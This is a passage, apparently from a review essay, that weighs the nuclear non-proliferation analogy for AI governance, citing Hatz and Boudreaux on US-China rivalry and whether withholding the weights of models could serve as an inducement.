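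Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it does not show that the bargain would work again.

One of the works she reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, suggests that rival powers have to take part in controlling a technology. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux doubts that the United States and China are close to a similar understanding about AI. Without one, Chinese companies can go on publishing the kind of models that American companies might offer only on conditions. If both governments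 did stop their companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models, access would become a better inducement within months, but only for models not yet released.
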